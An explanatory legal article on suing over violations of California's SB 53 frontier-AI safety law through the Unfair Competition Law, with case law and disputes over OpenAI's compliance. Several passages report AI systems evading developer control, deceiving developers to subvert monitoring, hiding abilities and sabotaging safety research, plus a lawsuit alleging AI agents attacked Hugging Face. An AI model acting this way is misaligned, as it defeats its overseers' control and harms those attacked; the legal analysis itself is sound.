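# Suing over SB 53 violations through the "unlawful" prong of California's Unfair Competition Law

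## What do SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law say?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, is a California statute about the safety of the largest AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its central rule requires a large AI developer to publish a document describing how it manages the risk of a catastrophe, and to do what the document describes. A developer that breaks its published safety commitments therefore breaks California law, but only the state's Attorney General can collect the resulting fines.

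California also has an older and far more general statute, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). It forbids unlawful business practices of every kind and lets private parties sue over them, often even when the law the business broke gives them no right to sue. Someone who lost money because an AI developer ignored its own safety framework might therefore try to sue under the UCL without waiting for the Attorney General. Whether that works depends heavily on the wording of the two statutes.

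### Which developers and which risks SB 53 covers

SB 53 is the smaller successor to SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. It made California the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with California's. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "very light-touch" and listed the changes that had narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

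*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text as reproduced in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Some of the law's duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones.

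Most of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", and the definition has two halves. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must also be doing at least one of the following:

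- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

A catastrophic risk must both meet the casualty threshold and involve one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them as alternatives, which would make the law much broader than it is. A chatbot that gives one user dangerous medical advice does not pose a catastrophic risk under this definition, however severe the harm to that user.

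The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm involving a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so investors' paper losses do not go toward the $1 billion.

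### The duties

Under the main duty, in section 22757.12(a), each large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, its documented protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards for models that reach them, the review before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The ten subjects also include the risk from the developer's internal use of its models, such as the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

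Developers largely choose what to write under these headings. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill sets no particular standards and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. So what a developer must do to "comply with" its framework varies from company to company. A commitment to run specific tests before every release is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" testing. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

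Section 22757.12(c) requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Much of the required content is routine: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took to meet the framework's requirements for that model. A developer can include all this in the system card or model card it already publishes with the model.

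"Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, and sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it does not count. A model that stays inside the company therefore requires no transparency report. But a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

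Section 22757.12(e) prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. A developer has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. The prohibition applies outside formal filings too, so a blog post or an interview could violate it.

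The last of the main duties is to report "critical safety incidents" under section 22757.13. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

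A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, and failing to follow it counts as a violation of SB 53.

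Outsiders can read a company's frameworks, transparency reports and other public statements, though developers may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. This is a problem for private plaintiffs, because only the state receives the documents most likely to reveal a breach.

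### The penalty clause

Under section 22757.15, a large frontier developer is subject to civil penalties if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. It "shall be recovered in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General."

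Some duties under SB 53 carry no civil penalty. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must publish transparency reports, report incidents and refrain from false statements about catastrophic risk, but section 22757.15 sets no penalty if it fails to do so. Even for large developers, the section does not penalize some violations, such as failing to keep the unredacted version of a redacted document for five years. These failures still violate the statute, which matters for a plaintiff whose claim depends on illegality rather than on a penalty.

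In *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law firm Mayer Brown wrote that the Attorney General's office enforces the act. But the clause gives the Attorney General exclusive power only to recover "a civil penalty described in this section". It does not mention court orders, refunds or private claims.

SB 53's safety chapter contains no private right of action, meaning a statutory right for private persons to sue over violations. The act's whistleblower provisions, which are in the Labor Code, do contain one. They protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee whose company retaliates can sue for an order stopping the retaliation and, after winning, recover attorney's fees. Users, competitors and victims of an AI-driven attack have no similar right to sue when a company violates its safety framework. Any claim they have must come from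 another law, and section 5 of the act does not limit "rights or remedies under existing law."

### The Unfair Competition Law

The UCL begins at section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which also contains SB 53's safety chapter. *Business and Professions Code section 17200*, in Public.Law's copy, defines unfair competition to include "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice" and misleading advertising. Lawyers call the three adjectives "prongs", and a plaintiff needs only one because they are joined by "or".

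A business practice falls under the unlawful prong when it violates some other law. Lawyers call that law the predicate statute and say that the plaintiff "borrows" its violation. The UCL does not list which statutes qualify, so almost any law a business can break may serve as the predicate. The unfair and fraudulent prongs can reach conduct that breaks no other law. The fraudulent prong is aimed at practices likely to deceive the public.

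The Unfair Competition Law gives courts limited remedies for an unlawful practice. Under section 17203, which Justia reproduces in its *2023 California Code* (2023), a court may issue an injunction, which is an order to stop doing something or, sometimes, to do it. A company that disobeys risks punishment for contempt. The court may also order whatever is necessary to return money or property that the defendant acquired through the practice. This is called restitution, and it differs from damages, which compensate a victim for harm. If a developer takes a subscriber's fee by means of an unlawful practice, a court can order the fee returned. If a cyberattack by an AI agent costs a hospital a week's revenue, a court cannot order the developer to repay that revenue as restitution, because the developer never received it.

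According to the opinion on FindLaw, the district attorney in *Abbott Laboratories v. Superior Court* alleged that patients, insurers and public health providers had overpaid for the drug Niaspan because a generic version was improperly delayed. The district attorney sought an injunction against further violations, restitution and civil penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff could have sought the injunction and restitution, but not the penalties.

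Section 17204 determines who may sue. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17204* gives the current list of public plaintiffs: the Attorney General, district attorneys, the city attorneys of cities with more than 750,000 people, and certain other county and city lawyers, some of whom need a district attorney's agreement. A private person may sue only if they have suffered an "injury in fact" and the unfair competition has cost them money or property.

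That last condition dates from 2004, when California voters passed Proposition 64, which limited private suits to people who had themselves suffered a loss. Earlier plaintiffs faced no traditional standing requirement, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions*, which calls the UCL of those years "an extremely potent weapon". Proposition 64 also changed section 17203. A private plaintiff who seeks relief on behalf of others must now meet the same standing test and satisfy section 382 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the basis for California class actions. Public prosecutors are exempt from both conditions.

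Only the public plaintiffs can recover civil penalties, which section 17206 caps at $2,500 per violation (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*, 2026). SB 53's maximum is 400 times as high, although a practice that affects many people may count as many violations under section 17206.

On November 16, 2026, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI under the UCL after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the UCL and public nuisance law, but not SB 53's penalty clause. Two months earlier, Pho (2026) had reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the incident.

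Plaintiffs of either kind have four years to sue after their claim accrues, under section 17208 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 17208*, 2026). In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the California Supreme Court held that the usual doctrines for extending a deadline to sue apply to the UCL. According to Seyfarth Shaw, these include the discovery rule, which can delay the start of the period until the plaintiff learns or should have learned of the wrong, and fraudulent concealment, which can extend the deadline when the defendant hid the wrong. Since SB 53's duties began on January 1, 2026, no claim based on them can expire before 2030. The discovery rule could matter a good deal because much of the evidence is in confidential reports.

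### What a private plaintiff must show

Under the two statutes, a private plaintiff needs four things. First, the developer must have violated a duty in SB 53, which for the framework means departing from something it committed to do. Second, there must be no legislative bar, meaning that SB 53 must not forbid private UCL claims based on it, either expressly or by clear implication. The dispute here will center on the words "only by the Attorney General". Third, the plaintiff must have standing, which requires having lost money or property because of the violation. Fourth, the case must offer a remedy worth having. The UCL gives private plaintiffs neither damages nor penalties, so the only remedy is an injunction unless the developer holds money it took from the plaintiff.

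## How can a plaintiff sue over a statute that gives no right to sue?

SB 53 lets the Attorney General collect penalties but gives users and competitors no claim, so a defendant would object that a private plaintiff can't sue over a violation. The California Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected this objection in cases involving other statutes, reasoning that the plaintiff is enforcing the UCL, which provides its own right to sue. The court has also recognized exceptions, and the hard questions about SB 53 concern those exceptions.

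### How borrowing works

Suppose a statute bans stores from selling a certain product and lets district attorneys fine stores that do. It has no provision on private suits, so a customer who loses money on an illegal sale cannot sue under it. But section 17200 of the UCL separately forbids any unlawful business practice, so the customer can sue under that section because the sale was unlawful. In that suit, the first statute matters only because it makes the sale illegal. The UCL determines who may sue, by when, and what the court may order.

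The usual wording of the doctrine comes from the California Supreme Court's *Farmers Ins. Exchange v. Superior Court* (1992), which took it from the Attorney General's brief. A UCL action "borrows" violations of other laws committed in the course of business and treats them as "unlawful practices independently actionable" under section 17200. The Attorney General had sued insurers for refusing to sell good drivers the discounted policies that a 1988 ballot measure required. The complaint alleged the same violations directly under the Insurance Code and again under the UCL. The trial court dismissed the direct claim because the state had not first gone to the Insurance Commissioner.

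The UCL claim survived, but the Supreme Court put it on hold until the Commissioner had dealt with the matter. Under this doctrine, called primary jurisdiction, a court that has the power to hear a case lets a specialist agency address it first. A plaintiff can therefore bring a UCL claim based on a statute even when a direct claim under that statute fails, but the court can delay the UCL claim if an agency has relevant expertise.

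The word "unlawful" entered the UCL in 1963. In *Barquis v. Merchants Collection Association* (1972), the California Supreme Court read it to cover "anything that can properly be called a business practice" and that the law forbids. In *Committee on Children's Television v. General Foods* (1983), a suit over breakfast cereal advertising, the court called it immaterial whether the state's food and drug law gave private people a right to sue, because the UCL gave them one anyway.

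### *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*

Fifteen years later, an unsympathetic plaintiff tested that rule in the California Supreme Court case *Stop Youth Addiction, Inc. v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998). A for-profit corporation sued Lucky Stores and more than 400 other retailers for selling cigarettes to minors, which is a crime under section 308 of the Penal Code. Its two-page complaint asked for an injunction, attorney's fees and $10 billion in "restitution", payable to the State of California. According to Justice Brown's dissent, the corporation's only shareholder was its lawyer's mother, who had put in a thousand dollars, and its only business was filing lawsuits. The corporation did not allege that it had been injured, and it did not need to, because section 17204 at that time let any person sue on behalf of the general public.

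Under section 308, a person who sells tobacco to a minor faces either a misdemeanor prosecution or a civil action by a city attorney, a county counsel or a district attorney. Because the section does not include private plaintiffs, Lucky argued that they should not be able to use the UCL to enforce indirectly a law that they cannot enforce directly. Lucky also argued that section 308 and the STAKE Act, a 1994 statute on tobacco sales to minors, formed a complete and exclusive system that left no room for private suits. The trial court dismissed the case, the Court of Appeal reversed the dismissal, and the Supreme Court agreed with the Court of Appeal by six votes to one.

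Lucky had conceded that public prosecutors could bring a UCL claim based on section 308, which meant that selling cigarettes to minors was an unlawful business practice under the UCL. The remaining dispute was whether a private plaintiff could also sue, and section 17204 allowed it. Justice Werdegar wrote for the majority that private plaintiffs get their power to sue from the UCL itself, not from each predicate statute.

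Lucky's second argument amounted to a claim of implied repeal, meaning that a later statute had silently cut back an earlier one. Courts presume strongly against implied repeal and accept it only when the two laws are too inconsistent to operate together. These laws can operate together, because a prosecutor can seek a fine while a private plaintiff seeks an injunction. The court also relied on section 17205, which makes UCL remedies cumulative to those under other state laws "unless otherwise expressly provided". It pointed out that the tobacco laws had no language making their remedies exclusive, whereas a statute on price labels in stores states that its remedies "are the exclusive remedies available to any person".

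At oral argument, Lucky's lawyer went further and suggested that section 308 "expressly" barred private claims. The court answered in a footnote that the section "conspicuously" does not make violators subject *only* to the actions it lists. SB 53's penalty clause contains the word "only", so this footnote may be the most important passage in the case for AI developers. The majority did not decide whether section 17205 always requires an express exclusion or whether the Legislature can sometimes withdraw the right to bring a UCL claim by implication.

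Public prosecutors disagreed about the case. The Attorney General warned of "vigilante justice" in a brief, while the California District Attorneys Association argued that private parties could bring such claims. The court's majority saw little danger to prosecutors, because a private suit took away none of their powers and the Attorney General could join it to seek the civil penalties that a private plaintiff could not.

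Justice Baxter joined the majority but wrote separately because he had doubts about the lawsuit. He thought the $10 billion looked like an estimate of the state's health care costs, which would make it damages, whatever it was called. He also worried that competitors, and perhaps the young smokers, could later sue the same stores for the same money.

Brown's dissent attacked the entire line of cases since 1972. She read section 17204 to let private parties bring complaints to public prosecutors, who would decide whether to sue. She also argued that the majority's reading violated the separation of powers, because choosing which violations to pursue is a job for the executive branch, whose officials, unlike private plaintiffs, answer to the public for their choices. She thought section 308, with its criminal and civil "sides", covered the whole field of punishment. She was also appalled that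 the plaintiff had apparently sent children into stores to buy cigarettes, which itself violated section 308.

Brown argued that even if private suits were allowed, a plaintiff should have to show an actual injury. Voters adopted that requirement in 2004 with Proposition 64, so a corporation like Stop Youth Addiction, which had lost nothing, could not sue today. The requirement also applied to cases already under way when it passed, as the California Supreme Court noted in *Branick v. Downey Savings* (2006). Proposition 64 did not change which laws a plaintiff can borrow, and the Supreme Court was still citing *Stop Youth Addiction* for the borrowing rule in 2013.

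### When another law blocks the claim

The leading case on the limits was a dispute over mobile phone prices. Los Angeles Cellular was one of only two companies licensed to provide cellular service in its area. It sold handsets below cost because each new subscriber was worth about $1,500 to it. Shops that sold handsets but were not able to sell service could not match its prices, and they sued. They lost under the state's Unfair Practices Act, which forbids below-cost sales only when the seller's purpose is to injure competitors or destroy competition. The company then argued that the UCL must allow whatever that act allowed.

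The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications, Inc. v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone Company* (1999) that to stop a UCL claim, "another provision must actually 'bar' the action or clearly permit the conduct". A law does not make conduct lawful just by failing to prohibit it. The court gave the example of the statute defining robbery, which does not authorize murder even though it does not outlaw it.

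The test therefore has two branches, and the first is a bar that stops the lawsuit. The court illustrated this bar with *Rubin v. Green* (1993), in which the owner of a mobile home park sued a resident and her lawyers for soliciting other residents to join litigation against him. California's "litigation privilege" gives people immunity from most civil suits over what they communicate in connection with litigation. The owner could not avoid that privilege by relabeling his claim as unfair competition.

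The second branch is the safe harbor, a law that affirmatively permits the conduct. It should matter less under the unlawful prong than under the unfair prong, which was at issue in *Cel-Tech*. If a plaintiff has shown that a practice violates a statute, that statute does not permit it, so the defendant would have to find permission in another law.

The test leaves some doubt about what counts as a bar, because *Cel-Tech* also contains a looser formula, under which courts may not override the Legislature if it "considered a situation and concluded no action should lie". That wording could cover a decision the Legislature never wrote into the statute. The difference matters a great deal in insurance law.

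#### The insurance cases

Section 790.03 of the Insurance Code lists unfair practices by insurers, such as failing to settle claims promptly and fairly. In 1979 the California Supreme Court held by a bare majority that private people could sue insurers for these practices, including people injured by an insurer's customer. The court reversed itself in *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Companies* (1988). The plaintiff had been hurt in a car accident, and the other driver's insurer twice failed to respond to her requests for a settlement, according to Quimbee's summary of the case. The court held that section 790.03 created no private right to sue. Part of the legislative history indicated that lawmakers had expected only the Insurance Commissioner to enforce it, and the 1979 decision had led to a great many lawsuits.

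*Moradi-Shalal* did not address the UCL. Plaintiffs who could no longer sue under section 790.03 soon tried to use violations of it as the basis for UCL claims, but the Courts of Appeal rejected those claims. One court wrote that the UCL gave "no toehold for scaling the barrier". These rulings are hard to reconcile with *Stop Youth Addiction*, since section 790.03, like the tobacco law, had public enforcers and no private right of action.

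The California Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013). After a fire damaged a commercial property she had insured, Yanting Zhang alleged that her insurer had advertised that it would promptly pay the true value of claims but never intended to. The insurer argued that this was really a section 790.03 claim. The court unanimously let her claim proceed because false advertising and bad faith toward an insured customer are wrongs under other laws, whether or not section 790.03 also covers them. It had used the same reasoning in *Manufacturers Life Ins. Co. v. Superior Court* (1995), which let an insurance agency base its UCL claim on antitrust law.

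Five justices in *Zhang* added that a plaintiff could not borrow section 790.03 itself because, in their view, *Moradi-Shalal* had established that the Legislature considered and rejected private enforcement. On this approach, "pleading around" a bar means relying solely on the barred statute, so a plaintiff who can point to a different law that the same conduct violated does not plead around the bar.

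Justice Werdegar, who wrote the 1998 opinion in *Stop Youth Addiction*, disagreed in a concurrence that Justice Liu joined. She argued that *Moradi-Shalal* had only declined to find a right to sue in the insurance statute, and that under her 1998 opinion and *Cel-Tech*, only a statute that forbids private suits should block a UCL claim. She added that UCL claims could not lead to the wave of damages suits that had worried the court in 1988, because the UCL does not allow damages.

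Her argument is hard to answer on the precedents alone. The majority inferred a bar from legislative history and an earlier court decision, without express words in the statute, which is close to what the court had refused to do in the tobacco case. But hers was the minority view, and a defendant can cite *Zhang* to argue that a UCL claim may be barred from relying on a statute even if the statute's text never mentions the UCL.

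#### A repealed right to sue

The California Supreme Court's *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) involved a statute that had once allowed private suits but no longer did. The federal Truth in Savings Act regulates what banks tell customers about their accounts. From 1991 it let customers sue for damages, but Congress repealed that provision effective September 30, 2001. Bank of America customers later brought a UCL class action based on violations of the act. The lower courts dismissed it, reasoning that Congress had intended the repeal to end private enforcement.

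The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Congress had left in place a savings clause, which preserves state laws on bank disclosures unless they are inconsistent with the federal act. A state law that borrows the federal rules is consistent with them. The court also repeated that a UCL action does not "enforce" the law it borrows, and noted that restitution and injunctions differ from the damages Congress had abolished. The federal government later told the US Supreme Court that the decision was correct and that the Court should not review the case, according to *Bank of America, N.A. v. Rose*, a page by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator.

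Lawyers have read the two 2013 decisions differently. The UCL Practitioner's *Supreme Court reconfirms broad scope of UCL's "unlawful" prong* (2013) took both to confirm that a plaintiff can borrow any law, whether or not that law gives a right to sue. Seyfarth Shaw took them as a win for defendants on the general question. In its reading, a plaintiff cannot borrow a statute if lawmakers specifically intended to bar private enforcement, and Rose and Zhang won only because exceptions applied.

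Seyfarth's reading fits *Zhang* better, because five justices excluded section 790.03 as a basis for UCL suits. It also fits *Rose*, where the court tied its holding to the savings clause. If a UCL suit literally never enforced the borrowed law, a ban on private enforcement could never block one, and the *Zhang* majority would have had no reason to exclude section 790.03. The principle must therefore have some limit, but neither opinion precisely defines how clear the lawmakers' intent must be.

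#### A complete system for one kind of dispute

A year later, in *Loeffler v. Target Corporation* (2014), the California Supreme Court found that one statute, the tax code, did displace the UCL. Customers had sued Target under the UCL and another consumer statute, the Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for charging them an amount for sales tax on hot coffee "to go", which they contended was exempt. They lost by four votes to three. According to FindLaw's summary of the decision, the tax code provides the exclusive means of resolving a dispute over whether a sale is taxable, and plaintiffs cannot use consumer protection law to avoid its limits and procedures.

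According to Seyfarth Shaw, the court also reasoned that the taxpayer in California is the retailer, not the customer. A consumer suit would have undermined the State Board of Equalization's primary jurisdiction over tax questions, as well as the tax code's safe harbor for retailers that had collected money from customers and passed it on to the state. The Washington Examiner's *Target can tax coffee sold to go, Calif. SC rules* (2014) lists among the dissenters Liu and Werdegar, the two justices who had wanted a narrower idea of a bar in *Zhang*.

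*Loeffler* is easier than *Zhang* to reconcile with *Stop Youth Addiction*. The tobacco laws in *Stop Youth Addiction* punished sellers but set up no procedure for deciding a customer's complaint. In *Loeffler*, the tax code had an agency and a procedure for deciding whether a sale was taxable, and the coffee buyers asked a court to decide that question instead. A statute that is long and detailed, or has a public enforcer, would not bar a UCL suit for that reason alone.

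### Contracts and company policies

Courts generally do not treat a breach of contract alone as "unlawful" under the UCL, because the plaintiff must borrow a violation of some other law, and a contract is not a law in the relevant sense. If a software company promises its customers 99.9% uptime and delivers less, the customers can sue for breach of contract and recover damages, but no statute or other rule of law forbade the downtime. In *Zhang* the California Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that a UCL suit "is not an all-purpose substitute for a tort or contract action".

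In *Zhang*, the plaintiff sued her insurer for breach of contract, but her claim of unlawful practices rested on the insurer's alleged bad faith. She alleged that it delayed unreasonably while her property deteriorated, withheld benefits, and falsely told her mortgage holder that she did not intend to repair the building. Statutes and judge-made law both require insurers to act fairly and in good faith toward their customers, whether or not the policy mentions that duty.

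A voluntary company policy is usually an even weaker basis for an "unlawful" claim than a contract. A company that posts its principles on a website may not have promised anyone anything, and it can abandon them without breaking the law. If the posting misled customers, the fraudulent prong may apply. An AI developer's safety framework had roughly this status in California before 2026, so a plaintiff would have had trouble identifying a law that the developer broke by ignoring it.

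When a statute requires a company to "comply with" its own document, as SB 53 does for large developers, departing from the document violates the statute. The plaintiff can then borrow the statute as the law that was violated and use the document to show what the statute required of that company.

Plaintiffs have based UCL claims on statutes that take their content from elsewhere. In *Rose*, the California Supreme Court mentioned two such statutes, one that adopts federal food-labeling regulations as California's own and a former one that made any violation of the federal law on real estate settlements a violation of state law too. But the outside text in those statutes came from another government and applied to everyone in the industry, whereas a safety framework is written by the defendant.

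### Questions to ask about a predicate statute

1. Does a law forbid what the business did? A contract or published policy is not enough, unless some law requires the business to follow it.

2. Does any statute expressly exclude UCL claims or make its own remedies exclusive? If it does, the claim fails under section 17205.

3. If there are no express words, is there strong evidence that lawmakers considered private enforcement and rejected it? Silence does not count, and neither does a list of public enforcers without more. Legislative history and earlier court decisions can count, as they did for section 790.03.

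4. Is there a savings clause that preserves other laws or remedies? One rescued the claim in *Rose* even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue.

5. Does the statute send this kind of dispute to a particular agency or procedure that the lawsuit would bypass? If the procedure is exclusive, the claim fails. If the agency merely has useful expertise, the court may make the plaintiff wait.

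6. Does some other law immunize the defendant or clearly permit the conduct?

7. If the plaintiff cannot borrow this statute, did the same conduct also break a different law that the plaintiff can borrow?

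## When has a developer violated SB 53?

A plaintiff suing over an SB 53 violation must first prove that the developer broke the law, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The state also has trouble checking compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law sets up no systematic way to verify compliance. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, called it "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

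Some breaches are much easier to prove than others:

| Duty | Who has it | What an outsider can see | SB 53 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Whether the document exists and covers the ten required subjects | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with extra contents for large ones | Whether the report appeared on time and is complete | Large developers only |
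| Follow the framework | Large developers | Public steps, but few internal ones | Yes |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | The statement, but often not the facts that contradict it | Large developers only |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Sometimes the incident, but not the report | Large developers only |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Nothing | Yes |

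### Evidence available to outsiders

A missing document is the simplest violation to prove. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model, so the plaintiff needs only the release date and a dated copy of the developer's website. Publishing the report a week late is still a violation. Business groups asked the Legislature for a 60-day right to cure and for enforcement focused on material failures, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the enacted law contains neither. Outsiders can also catch a developer that changes its framework without publishing a justification, because anyone can archive the page. A tracking service, ConductAtlas (2026), already logs changes to the page where OpenAI publishes its framework.

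A false statement is harder to prove because the plaintiff must show that it was materially false or misleading, which usually depends on the developer's own tests and logs. Later disclosures can help. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). To prove a violation, the plaintiff would also need a public statement that the undisclosed incidents made misleading, such as a claim to have disclosed them all.

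Even then, the developer can invoke the good-faith exception, which requires it to have acted reasonably as well as in good faith. An executive who sincerely repeats an outdated test result acts in good faith, but perhaps not reasonably if they could have learned of a newer result with a phone call. California courts generally make the party that relies on an exception prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to prove both.

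Most of these duties also depend on whether the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train the model, and developers seldom publish that figure. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that a fixed threshold will miss equally powerful models that took less computing to train. A plaintiff therefore can't assume that the law covers a company's newest or most capable model. The company's own framework may not settle the question either. OpenAI, for example, applies its framework to models covered by the EU's AI Act as well as SB 53, and the EU's threshold is ten times lower.

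### Developers below the revenue threshold

Suppose a startup with $200 million in sales trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. It tells customers that the model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, although its own tests showed otherwise. The startup has violated section 22757.12(e), which applies to every frontier developer. But the Attorney General cannot collect a penalty under SB 53, because the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers and the startup's sales are too low for it to be one.

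The UCL may then be the only way to sanction the violation, since it covers unlawful practices that carry no penalty of their own. The startup would probably cite the Legislature's finding that the law should avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". That finding explains why smaller developers have fewer duties and face no fines, but it does not make the duties they have optional.

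However, a smaller developer has no duty to adopt a framework. If it publishes one voluntarily and ignores it, a plaintiff cannot rely on the duty to comply and would have to show that the document was a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

This gap matters mainly for independent, early-stage companies. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a laboratory owned by a large technology company exceeds the threshold from the start. The test is also based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a fast-growing startup can remain below the threshold for many months after its sales surge.

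### The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI

The Midas Project is a nonprofit watchdog that supported SB 53 in the Legislature. In February 2026 and again in September, it publicly accused OpenAI of violating the law. OpenAI denied both accusations.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards against a model "going rogue", for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them, according to Nolan's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

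OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion. But OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

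Critics disputed both parts of the reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The admission of ambiguity probably hurts OpenAI in court. California courts can read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and a developer writes its framework alone. Courts have not settled whether that rule applies to SB 53 frameworks, but under section 5 of the act they must construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes. The duty to "comply with" a framework would barely constrain a developer if it could choose the most convenient reading of its framework after a release.

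The dispute over autonomy favors OpenAI more. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, the plaintiff would have to use public benchmark scores to contradict experts who had full access to the model.

OpenAI might also argue that the Preparedness Framework was not the document SB 53 required it to follow. It published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for that purpose, but only in May 2026. Large developers needed a published framework from January 1, so OpenAI would have to identify another document that served as its framework in February. If there was none, OpenAI had violated the duty to publish one.

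#### The missing risk tiers

The September accusation concerned OpenAI's new *Frontier Governance Framework*, which considers four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for every category except harmful manipulation. For instance, a model at the highest loss-of-control tier can evade human control so well that monitoring cannot reliably detect it.

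*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published no tiers for its major releases since May. These were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Their system cards used the Preparedness Framework instead. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level. But the framework does not assess loss of control, according to the Midas Project.

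OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. But OpenAI also designates the newer document as its frontier AI framework under SB 53, which requires the company to comply with that framework.

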